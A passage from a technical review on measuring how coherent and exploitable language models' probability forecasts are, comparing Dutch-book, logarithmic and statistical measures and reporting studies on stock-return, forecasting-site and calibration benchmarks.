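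Researchers in artificial intelligence developed their own measures of inconsistency for collections of probabilistic statements, often based on the distance to the nearest consistent collection. *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) showed that such distance measures coincide with Dutch-book measures from philosophy, and that linear programs can compute them. Dragonevskiy credits both groups for the equivalence between profit and distance. Andrews applied the linear program to language models and proposed using it as both a score and a training penalty.

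An example in *Practical Reasoning, Inconsitency and Modelling* (Finger, 2016) shows a weakness of capping the total stake. Suppose someone assigns 60% to both a claim and its negation, then adds a contradiction at 10%. Finger remarks that the larger set seems more inconsistent, but L is 0.1 with or without the contradiction. If the limit were instead one ticket per claim, adding the contradiction would raise the profit from 0.2 to 0.3. By the same duality argument, the profit under that limit equals the smallest total adjustment that would make the probabilities consistent. This version counts every mistake, but it also tends to grow with the number of questions, so a long questionnaire would look worse than a short one.

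De Bona and Finger also proved that no measure can have all of three attractive properties:

- **Consistency:** the score is zero exactly when the answers are consistent.
- **Continuity:** a tiny change in an answer makes only a tiny change in the score.
- **Independence:** removing an answer doesn't change the score if the answer belongs to no minimal inconsistent group, meaning an inconsistent group that would become consistent if it lost any one member.

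The election example shows how they conflict. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of a landslide, a 20% chance of a narrow win and a 50% chance of winning at all. Any two of these answers are consistent, but the three together are off by 20 percentage points, and L is 0.067. If the landslide forecast rises to 50.1%, it exceeds the forecast for winning at all, which is inconsistent. Those two answers are then a minimal inconsistent group by themselves, and the narrow win no longer belongs to any such group. By independence, dropping the narrow win can't change the score. But the two remaining answers are off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the tiny increase in the landslide forecast would have to cut the score almost to zero. De Bona and Finger respond by weakening independence. The linear program satisfies the other two properties.

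### Prices that move as the bettor trades

Paleka and colleagues keep the profit finite without a cap on stakes. They treat each answer as the opening price of an automated market maker, which accepts every trade but changes its price with each one. They use a logarithmic version of the market scoring rules that Robin Hanson introduced. A bettor who moves a price from p₀ to p′ receives log p′ − log p₀ dollars if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. One of these is always a loss. For example, moving a price from 50% to 60% earns 18 cents if the event happens and loses 22 cents if it doesn't.

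For an event and its negation, the best guaranteed profit has an exact formula. Let a be the model's probability for the event and b its probability for the negation. The bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. The combined profit from the two markets is:

- 2 log p − log[a(1 − b)] if the event happens
- 2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b] if it doesn't

A higher p increases the profit in one case and reduces it in the other, so the worst case is best when the two profits are equal. Setting them equal gives

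p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b)

Write S for √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b). Then p = √(a(1 − b)) / S, and putting this back into either profit gives

guaranteed profit = −2 log S

If a and b add up to 1, then S is a + (1 − a) = 1 and the profit is zero. The formula also works for two wordings of the same question, with the second wording's probability in place of 1 − b. If the two wordings get probabilities of 70% and 40%, the bettor moves both prices to 55.5% and is guaranteed a profit of 9.5 cents. Most of the other checks have no convenient formula, so Paleka and colleagues move the prices in small steps that raise the profit equally in every outcome, and stop when the prices are coherent.

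### Where the two measures disagree

One model might give an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, while another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1. The linear program gives 0.05 for both pairs, because the smallest adjustment that makes either pair sum to 1 moves each answer by five percentage points. The logarithmic measure gives 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, more than five times as much.

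This is because the logarithmic measure depends on proportional changes in a probability. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.89 implies an 11% chance that it won't happen, which is eleven times the 1% it gives when asked directly about the negation. In the (0.5, 0.6) pair, the two figures for the negation are 50% and 60%, and the second is only a fifth larger than the first.

Paleka and colleagues object to linear measures on these grounds, and for some uses they are clearly right. An insurer would charge about eleven times as much to cover a dam with an 11% chance of failing within a year as one with a 1% chance. The difference between 50% and 60% would matter far less. The logarithmic measure also gives little weight to small errors near the middle of the scale, where halving the gap cuts the score to roughly a quarter.

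The linear program's result is easy to interpret because it is in percentage points of probability. It suits someone who will make many bets or decisions of about the same size, for whom an error of five points matters equally wherever it occurs. It also covers a whole panel of questions at once, whereas Paleka and colleagues score each small group separately and then combine the scores. Its score also has an upper limit. A model that gives 99.9% to both a claim and its negation scores 0.499 in the linear program but 5.5 on the logarithmic measure, so a few such pairs could dominate an average of logarithmic scores.

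Neither measure seems right for every purpose. A researcher who already has the answers can compute both with almost no extra work, and a ranking of models that holds under both is more convincing.

### A statistical test

Paleka and colleagues also offer a measure to test whether an inconsistency is too large to be noise. They imagine an ideal forecaster who runs an accurate simulation of the world n times and reports how often each event happened. These reports would be slightly inconsistent by chance. The standard deviation of each report is √(P(1 − P)/n), where P is the true probability, so the errors are largest when P is near 50%.

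For an event and its negation, the score is the gap |a + b − 1| divided by √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001). The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the model is certain of both answers. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400 and count a violation when the gap is more than 2.58 standard deviations, which corresponds to a score above 0.129. An ideal forecaster would exceed this threshold about 1% of the time. They stress that the noise level controls how strict the test is and is not an estimate of how noisy any particular model is.

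The table compares the three measures on pairs of probabilities for an event and its negation.

| Probabilities | Linear program | Logarithmic measure | Statistical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.00 and 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.096 |

The bottom two rows are both off by one percentage point, but the logarithmic measure differs between them by a factor of 100. A model that rounds 0.4% down to zero can therefore lose as much as one that is off by ten points in the middle of the scale.

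### Bettors who combine only a few claims

The linear program lets the bettor use every answer at once. In Dragonevskiy's scale of coherence, a bettor in class Tₖ may combine at most k claims, and only if the claims fit a rule on a fixed list. The guaranteed profit for the class is the largest value of L for any single permitted group of claims.

Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model gives 0.4 to each and 0.7 to "A or B". A bettor limited to two claims finds nothing to exploit, because each pair of answers fits some probability distribution:

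- A and B fit a distribution with 40% on A, 40% on B and 20% on neither.
- A and "A or B" fit one with 40% on A, 30% on B and 30% on neither.
- B and "A or B" fit one with 30% on A, 40% on B and 30% on neither.

But no single distribution fits all three answers, since 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, not 0.7. A bettor who can combine three claims sells a third of a ticket on A and a third of a ticket on B for 0.267 in total, and buys a third of a ticket on "A or B" for 0.233. The payouts cancel in every outcome, so the bettor keeps a profit of 0.033.

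Some inconsistencies only appear in much larger groups. Suppose a model gives each of the 20 teams in a league a probability of 1/19 of winning the title. A bettor who could combine only 19 claims would find no inconsistency, because any 19 of these probabilities add up to 1, but all 20 add up to 1.053. Selling a twentieth of a ticket on every team earns 0.0026, which is small because the error is spread over so many answers.

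### What makes full coherence hard to check

Andrews notes that the time needed to solve the linear program grows polynomially with the number of events and outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar's largest panel has 248 events and 256 outcomes, which a computer can handle easily. But the program has a condition for every outcome, so even a few dozen logically independent claims make it too large to write out.

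Finger describes the general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, of deciding whether any probability distribution over possible worlds matches the probabilities assigned to a set of logical formulas. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other with this property. A short proof exists because if any distribution fits k probabilities, then so does one that gives positive probability to at most k + 1 worlds. The problem is this hard because it includes logic puzzles as a special case. If every condition in a puzzle is given a probability of 1, the probabilities are coherent exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast general test for coherence would also be a fast way to solve logic puzzles.

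Writing out this particular program in full takes a lot of space because there are so many outcomes, but that doesn't establish how long the best possible method would take, which is still unknown. Finger's group has developed four algorithms for the problem and published open-source implementations.

Fixing the group size avoids the difficulty. Three yes-or-no claims have at most eight joint outcomes, however many other claims there are, so checking each triple takes only a tiny linear program. But a model that passes on every triple could still be inconsistent across groups of four or more claims.

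### Thresholds and averages

A score is hard to interpret unless researchers state which measure and denominator they used, which claims the bettor could combine, and how they merged the scores from different groups into one number.

Paleka and colleagues report the average score and the share of groups that fail, meaning those with a logarithmic profit of at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match a forecast that gives the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. A threshold of 0.01 would be much stricter in the linear program, where a negation pair reaches it when its probabilities total 102%. Failure rates from the two measures are therefore not comparable, even at the same threshold. With any threshold, a small difference in profit can also decide whether a group passes or fails. Andrews and Sarkar partly avoid this problem by reporting the average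 and how many cases exceed each of three levels.

A median pooled across several types of check can hide a large inconsistency in one of them, as Dragonevskiy found. Before measuring anything, he decided to end the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model. He tested four small models on negations, paraphrases, conjunctions and transitivity (if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z). The pooled medians were all 0.024 or lower, which met his criterion for stopping. But when he looked at negations separately, the smallest model's median was 0.472 in the Russian yes-or-no format. The highest possible value is 0.5, so this model was giving nearly the same extreme answer to a claim and its negation. It could still pass most of the other checks, because a model that confidently gives the same answer to everything satisfies them automatically. Dragonevskiy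 kept his original verdict and labelled the breakdown as post hoc.

### Rounding and noise

Even a perfectly coherent model can have a score above zero, and the simpler cause is rounding. Rounding to four decimal places changes each answer by at most 0.00005, so by duality the guaranteed profit can't exceed that amount, which is the limit given earlier. A measured profit well above this limit needs another explanation.

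Random variation between answers is more troublesome, because it produces a profit even when the model has no systematic inconsistency. Suppose a model's answers to an event and its negation are each 48% or 52%, independently and with equal probability. Half the time, both answers are 48% or both are 52%, so their total misses 100% by four points and the linear program gives 0.02. The average profit is therefore 0.01. The errors don't cancel out, because the bettor buys when the total is below 100% and sells when it is above. The logarithmic measure would average only about 0.0008 here, because it gives little weight to small gaps near 50%.

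Asking more questions of the same kind makes the estimate of 0.01 more precise but doesn't remove this effect. The researcher has to repeat the same questions to measure the noise or average it out, as described earlier.

The result also depends on which questions are in the sample, and a confidence interval estimates how much. Andrews and Sarkar calculate theirs with a bootstrap. They randomly draw a new sample of dates from the 50 in their data, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average profit. They do this 20,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They keep both stocks from each date together because forecasts for the same day may have similar errors, and treating them as independent could make the interval too narrow. The same problem arises with the checks of Paleka and colleagues when one base question appears in several groups.

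### Comparing different sets of questions

Adding questions to a set can raise the profit the linear program finds but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new answers. So a model that scores 0.004 on 14 questions isn't necessarily more coherent than one that scores 0.006 on 52.

Adding questions can raise the average even if they have no logical connection to the old ones. Suppose the forecasts for one stock score 0.01 on Monday and 0.03 on Tuesday, while those for another score 0.03 on Monday and 0.01 on Tuesday. Each stock averages 0.02, but a bettor with access to both would use the forecasts with the higher score each day and average 0.03. To find out whether questions about two stocks jointly add inconsistency, Andrews and Sarkar therefore compare the full panel with the two separate sets combined, rather than with either stock alone.

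A model can answer a new question without increasing the bettor's guaranteed profit by using the probability that the nearest coherent forecast implies for the new event. Schervish and colleagues found a similar result for conditional bets. If a bookmaker's prices for three exclusive outcomes add up to less than 1, applying Bayes' rule to those prices gives a conditional price that doesn't increase the gambler's rate of profit. An increase in profit on a larger panel is therefore informative about the new answers, provided that the old answers stay the same and the researcher has allowed for noise. The safest way to compare models is to give them all the same questions in the same format, with the same number of repetitions.

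## How exploitable model forecasts are, and whether that tracks accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models their 14 one-day stock questions in the same format. The profit a bettor could guarantee differed between models by a factor of almost 100, while the models' accuracy differed very little. But the more coherent models were mostly the more accurate ones, and Paleka and colleagues found a similar pattern among older models. If the pattern is reliable, researchers could use coherence to judge forecasts long before anyone knows the outcomes. However, coherence and accuracy might go together for several other reasons.

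### Fifteen models on the same questions

The test covered two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. Each query showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. Of the study's 365,100 queries, 345,500 went to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Andrews and Sarkar made it their main model partly because early trials on other data suggested it was unusually coherent. They asked it the 14 questions five times and the other models once.

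The average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on six. The average is about 40 times the most that rounding could produce. It is still small in practical terms, since on a typical stock-day, changing each answer by at most a fraction of a percentage point would make the whole set coherent.

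Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent model, with an average profit of 0.1994. On average, at least one of its answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. For comparison, a model that answered 50% to every question would score 0.25.

The other 13 models fell between these two, including five Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5) and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra). All eight therefore gave less coherent forecasts on average than GPT-OSS-120B, which is older and less capable. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, so some differences may come from how much each model reasoned before answering.

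The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. They had little room to differ because next-day stock returns are hard to predict. A forecaster that gives each of the four bins 25% scores 0.2143 on this panel, whichever bin the return falls in. One that assumes returns follow a bell curve can expect to score about 0.205 if they do. Only 32 of the 105 pairs of models had a statistically clear difference in Brier score, but 101 had a clear difference in the profit a bettor could guarantee.

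### Questions that link stocks or days

GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the questions connected two stocks. Adding the 16 joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024 (95% interval 0.0020 to 0.0030) compared with the two separate sets combined. That increase is larger than the model's average profit in the one-stock test. Including the second stock's returns in the prompt also made the answers about a single stock less coherent.

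Questions that connected several days had a similar effect. It is harder to say whether longer forecasts are less coherent in general, because the introduction in the three-day prompt also tells the model to think about three days. This affected even the answers about the first day, which were significantly more coherent in the three-day version than in the two-day version. Andrews and Sarkar therefore recommend comparing sets of questions that cover the same number of days.

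Comparing linked and dispersed sets of eight questions each tests whether the logical links themselves are responsible for the profit. For two stocks, the average profit was 0.00097 higher on the linked sets than on the dispersed ones.

In the two-day version, the joint questions ask whether the return will be in a given bin on one day and in the same bin, or a different bin, on the other day. The linked sets contain both questions for one of the bins, so the two probabilities must add up to that bin's probability. The dispersed sets contain only one of the two questions for each bin. The linked sets had no extra questions, but they gave a profit 0.0021 higher than the dispersed sets (interval 0.0019 to 0.0023), so the model's answers were more exploitable when they had to satisfy an extra condition.

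### Small changes to the prompt

The same model can look much more or less coherent depending on the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar tested this on GPT-OSS-120B with the one-day questions, changing one feature of the prompt at a time.

Telling the model how many of the 60 past returns fell in each bin made its forecasts more coherent. Telling it to count them itself and then adjust the proportions using its own judgement made them much less coherent, possibly because it counted or adjusted differently in each session. Naming the company reduced coherence a little, and adding a recent headline about it reduced coherence a lot. The headline might still have made the forecasts more accurate, so less coherent forecasts aren't necessarily worse to act on.

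Asking about an event and its complement in one query reduced the profit, but pairing less closely related events increased it. With all 14 questions in one query, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently apply the rules of probability to this panel when given every question at once.

Averaging the answers from up to five rounds helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five. Random variation therefore explains little of this model's incoherence.

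Andrews and Sarkar also tested the effect of adding a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the seven notes they tried significantly increased the profit, in some cases about tenfold. The increases were largest when the user wrote "my gut says the probability is around 70%" or reported feeling really optimistic. Remarks about having had coffee that morning and about a phone battery at 70% also had significant effects.

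A note like this makes forecasts incoherent if it pushes the answers to opposite questions in the same direction. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the return falls in a certain bin and a 70% chance that it doesn't. If the mention of 70% raises the first answer to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, the two add up to 110%. A coherent forecaster might treat someone's optimism as a reason to expect a higher return, but it would then lower the probability of a loss by as much as it raised the probability of a gain.

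Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years in the future. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the profit for the next day. Going further than two years ahead seemed to make no difference. These prompts were also longer and asked the model to assume the company's shares would still be trading, which may account for some of the increase.

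All these prompt tests used one model. Andrews and Sarkar note that they haven't shown the 15 models would keep the same order under different prompts, so their ranking applies only to the standard prompt.

### Earlier results on real forecasting questions

Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, including OpenAI's gpt-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1, on questions from forecasting sites and news articles. They published the most detailed results for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. A group of answers fails if its logarithmic profit is at least 0.01, the level of inconsistency in giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

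The table shows how often o1-mini failed each check and how average logarithmic profit correlated with Brier score across all the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues analysed. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, site questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
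|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
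| All checks combined | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

o1-mini failed the simplest check, Negation, more than half the time. Its average logarithmic profit for that check on the site questions was 0.07, roughly what a bettor could make from a model that gave 50% to an event and 75% to its negation. It did best on the And and Consequence checks, which are easier to pass because they only require the answers to stay within certain limits. The Or check also only sets limits, but o1-mini failed almost half of the Or groups.

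The conditional checks, Cond and CondCond, were the best guides to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found correlations with accuracy between 0.69 and 0.92 for these checks, on both sets of questions and with either the logarithmic profit or their statistical score. This may be partly because a forecaster can't pass the checks by answering 50% to everything.

The other correlations are less reliable. For ExpEvidence on the site questions, the correlation is 0.20 with the logarithmic profit and 0.77 with the statistical score. For Negation, it is 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. Ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures give 40 correlations, all based on a small group of forecasters, so a few would probably look strong by chance. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including them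 would have made the link with accuracy look stronger.

Later results look better, but they come from different questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reused the questions about events up to 2028 and reports average logarithmic profits of 0.030 for Paraphrase and 0.010 for Consequence from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The o1-mini figures were 0.06 to 0.07 for Paraphrase and 0.03 for Consequence, on questions about the near future.

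*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did extremely well on two other kinds of check, one for outcomes that can't happen together and one for outcomes that imply one another. Both compare the possible outcomes of a single event. A model that sees those outcomes together can make its probabilities agree, as GPT-OSS-120B did when it saw all 14 stock questions. A model that scores well this way may still fail many checks when it is asked the questions separately.

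### Why coherent models might be more accurate

In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This seems to support using coherence as a stand-in for accuracy, but at least three things could produce such a correlation even if coherence were unrelated to a model's knowledge of the world.

An incoherent set of forecasts always has a worse Brier score than the coherent set closest to it, measured by total squared difference. For example, suppose a model gives 60% to both an event and its negation. Exactly one of them will happen, so the model's average Brier score on the two questions is 0.26. Changing both answers to 50% would improve the score to 0.25 whatever happens.

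Andrews and Sarkar calculate both measures from the same 14 answers, so incoherence worsens the Brier scores in their ranking. For Mistral Small 3.2, the penalty is at least 0.003, a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst scores of the 15 models. The penalty could be several times larger, because this minimum assumes that only one answer in each panel needs to change.

The arithmetic matters less in the study by Paleka and colleagues because they calculated Brier scores from answers to the original questions, while most answers in their consistency checks were to new questions written from those originals.

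Some models may also have already seen the outcomes. A model that had memorised a stock's return could answer all 14 questions correctly, and so be both perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the test period, but several of the other models have training data from after that period. Andrews and Sarkar warn that this may have affected those models' Brier scores. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such leaks make many published accuracy results hard to trust. The Brier scores here are too close to those of simple guesses for memorisation to have been widespread, but they span such a narrow range that even a little memorisation could change the ranking.

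The third explanation is general ability, since a more capable model may be better at both logic and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. For comparison, they correlated the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with their Brier scores, and found correlations of 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency score predicted Brier scores slightly better, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, and Cond predicted them much better.

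This is some evidence that consistency predicts forecasting performance better than general ability does, but MMLU is only a rough measure of ability. Andrews and Sarkar don't report a similar comparison. In their ranking, however, GPT-OSS-120B came ahead of several stronger models, which shows that coherence doesn't depend only on general ability.

Researchers could test this better by holding the model fixed and checking whether prompts that make it more coherent also make it more accurate. In the closest evidence so far, Paleka and colleagues adjusted gpt-4o-mini's forecasts to be more consistent on particular checks, but its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Coherence may therefore be useful for comparing models' accuracy when nobody has tried to make them coherent, but much less useful once developers start to optimise it.

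### Coherent forecasters with no skill

A forecaster can easily be coherent without knowing anything. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 stock questions can be used to compare four forecasters that ignore the data. The Brier scores for the forecaster that predicts a bell curve and the one that is certain of a single middle bin are calculated assuming that returns follow a bell curve.

| Forecaster | Guaranteed profit | Brier score |
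|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0 | about 0.205 |
| 25% for each bin | 0 | 0.214 |
| 50% for every question | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Certain of one middle bin | 0 | about 0.38 |

The forecaster that is always certain can't be exploited but has by far the worst Brier score. When its chosen bin is wrong, which happens about two-thirds of the time, it gets eight of the 14 answers completely wrong. The forecaster that always says 50% is more accurate, even though a bettor could make a larger profit from it than from any of the 15 models. Forecasters that give a bettor no guaranteed profit can have almost any level of accuracy.

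Paleka and colleagues use ten consistency checks. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of them, and one that is certain of a single complete account of the future passes all ten. The researchers expect that it would be hard for a forecaster to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world, which seems right, but that picture could still be wrong.

A high guaranteed profit is more informative about a model's accuracy than a low one. If a model's answers contradict one another, some of them must differ from the true probabilities, and the guaranteed profit gives a minimum for the largest error. A profit of zero doesn't show whether any of the answers are wrong.

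### Calibrated but incoherent

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is the usual test of whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted, and measuring it requires known outcomes. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration isn't enough. A model that answers 40% of a test's questions correctly can be perfectly calibrated on that test by giving 40% confidence to every answer, but this doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is also incoherent if the model gives 40% to each of three competing answers to the same question, since those probabilities total 120%.

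The main experiments used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and measured its confidence in three ways: the probability it stated that its answer was correct, the token probabilities for "True" and "False" when it checked its own answer, and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. The agreement method was much better calibrated, with a typical error of 0.251 on factual questions, compared with 0.778 for stated probabilities and 0.700 for token probabilities.

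They then tested the agreement method on questions that take two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and where that person was born. The model should be at least as confident about the second step when it is given the correct answer to the first, but it was less confident on 31% of the questions. In smaller tests on five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%.

Stated probabilities broke the same rule only 4.9% of the time, because nearly all of them were close to 100% and two answers of 100% satisfy the rule automatically. These high answers made the method look the most coherent here, but they also made it the worst calibrated.

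Reading the 31% as a rate of incoherence has two problems. First, even the agreement method was not especially well calibrated, so the experiment is weak evidence that a model can be both well calibrated and incoherent. Second, some of the violations may be coherent. Suppose a model is wrongly sure that Steven Spielberg directed a film, and knows where he was born. It will answer the full question, about the director's birthplace, with great confidence. If it then learns that the director was someone obscure, it should become less confident about the birthplace, because the new information corrects its mistaken belief about the director.

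Matta and colleagues found mixed evidence for their conclusion that calibration and coherence are largely separate. Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. Step-by-step reasoning barely changed how much the model's confidence depended on the wording of a question, but it reduced the average inconsistency between two-step questions and their parts from 0.244 to 0.144, so one kind of coherence improved along with calibration. In a separate comparison, a version of Llama with extra training on human feedback was slightly better calibrated than the original but 15% worse on the two-step test.

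*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal et al., 2025) also found incoherent beliefs in models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task. Good average results on a set of outcomes therefore don't guarantee that a model's answers will make sense when a user combines several of them.

### Calibration error without outcomes

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) works out exactly what incoherence can establish about calibration. It starts with an example in which a model's answers are calibrated but always inconsistent. The model correctly answers 0% or 100% when asked whether an event will happen, but always answers 50% when asked about the negation. If the event happens half the time, both sets of answers are calibrated, even though each pair adds up to 50% or 150% instead of 100%.

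These errors cancel out on average, as they must when the answers are calibrated. If a model is calibrated on a question, its average answer equals the frequency of the event. The frequencies of an event and its negation add up to 100%, so the average answers must as well. If they add up to 119%, we can tell without knowing any outcomes that at least one of the two sets of answers is miscalibrated.

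A bettor can sometimes prove more than this by varying the stakes. Kato lets the stake on each question depend on the model's answer to that question, but not on its answers to the others. If the model's answers are calibrated, events it gives a 75% chance happen 75% of the time, so a bet that depends only on that answer is fair. No strategy of this kind can then make money on average, even if the bettor knew the outcomes. So if a strategy makes an average profit when every bet is settled in the worst possible way for the bettor, the answers can't all be calibrated. If the stake on each question is at most one ticket, the profit averaged over the questions is also a lower bound on the average calibration error, which Kato calls a certificate.

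The following example shows why researchers can't simply use the average inconsistency instead. A model gives these four pairs of answers equally often:

| Event | Negation | Sum | Average change needed per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| 100% | 50% | 150% | 25 points |
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| 100% | 25% | 125% | 12.5 points |

The average change needed is 18.75 points, or 3/16, but the model's average calibration error could be as low as 6.25 points, or 1/16. It is that low if the model's answers about the event are always right. The 50% answers about the negation are then calibrated, because the negation is true in one of those two cases and false in the other. Only the 75% and 25% answers are miscalibrated, each by 25 points, and they make up a quarter of all the answers. Kato proves that no other pattern of outcomes gives a smaller error, so an audit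 can infer from the answers only that the calibration error is at least 1/16, a third of the average change needed.

A certificate also can't identify which answers are miscalibrated. If a model's answers to a question and its negation add up to 119% on average, the whole error could be in either set, with the other perfectly calibrated. A certificate of zero means only that the answers don't rule out calibration. The forecaster who is always certain of one stock-return bin would get zero, however often it was wrong.

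Kato tested the method on four models that sort short texts into categories, including Jev and a small Qwen model. One set of texts was news stories in four categories, and the other was encyclopedia entries in 14. He fixed the analysis in advance and planned to test each model on both sets, but dropped Jev from the encyclopedia test after a pilot. The seven remaining certificates were all positive, ranging from 0.029 for Jev on the news stories to 0.194 for Qwen on the encyclopedia entries. Each certificate became positive after between 170 and 1,580 texts.

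The correct categories for these texts were known, so Kato could also estimate the models' actual calibration errors. The certificates were between about half and nine-tenths of those estimates, so much of these models' calibration error could be detected from the inconsistency of their answers alone. The share may well be smaller for forecasting than for sorting texts, because a model's forecasts can be perfectly consistent with each other and still be wrong.

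## Betting across different wordings and across updates

A model can be coherent within each of two question formats and still lose money to a bettor who uses both. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by giving a 35% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March and a 65% chance that it won't. When the same claims appear as statements to be marked true or false, it gives them 55% and 45%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so there is no Dutch book within either format. But a bettor can pay the model 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bank cuts rates, then sell it back to the model for 55 cents, keeping 20 cents whether or not the bank cuts rates.

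This is a cross-wording bet, in which the bettor buys a claim at the price the model gives under one wording and sells it at the higher price the model gives under another. It uses two tickets, so the guaranteed profit per unit staked is half the gap between the prices, or 10 cents here. The only logical fact the bettor needs is that both wordings describe the same event.

Andrews thinks inconsistencies between paraphrases should count against a model. He suggests specifying the formal problem first and then writing several descriptions of it, so it is clear what they are supposed to share. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models give the same probability to different descriptions of one event, a condition called extensionality. Answers from separate conversations often violated it, but stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

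### Four small models in two formats

Dragonevskiy measured the profit from betting across different wordings on four open models, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. He built 600 groups of related claims and asked about them in three formats, with and without irrelevant text, making 9,360 queries per model. The median profit from bets within a single format was below his preset threshold of 0.05 for every model. He then compared each claim's prices in the two formats that had given usable answers, Russian yes-or-no and English true-or-false.

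| Model | Median profit within a format | Average profit across two formats | Claims with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

An average profit of 0.151 means the smallest model's two prices for the same claim differed by about 30 percentage points on average. A profit above 0.25 requires a gap of more than 50 points. The 7-billion-parameter model had gaps that large on 13.3% of claims, and those claims account for at least half of its average profit. It was also more exploitable than the 3-billion-parameter model, so exploitability didn't fall steadily with model size.

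The first two columns of figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very large gaps raise an average without moving a median. The comparison across formats is also weaker evidence than the verdict on the 0.05 threshold, because Dragonevskiy chose the comparison after seeing the data, and he labels it as post hoc. The threshold itself was "pre-registered" only in a dated file in the project's own directory, not with an outside registry.

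The two formats also differ in language. A small model with weak Russian might misread some of the Russian questions, which would produce a gap even if the model handled rewordings within one language perfectly. Andrews and Sarkar's results with irrelevant notes suggest that sensitivity to wording isn't limited to small models or to translation, but they don't show how large Dragonevskiy's gaps would be in English alone.

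### Coherent because certain

In a later experiment, Dragonevskiy checked whether the near-zero profits within a format came from sensible probabilities or from extreme ones. He scored the confidence of each answer on a scale based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An answer of 50% scores 0, 95% scores about 0.7, 99% scores about 0.92, and 0% or 100% scores 1.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. For every type of check, at least nine-tenths of its answers scored 0.70 or more, meaning probabilities above about 95% or below about 5%. The 3-billion-parameter model was nearly as extreme. Most of the smallest model's scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, meaning probabilities of roughly 81% to 95% or 5% to 19%.

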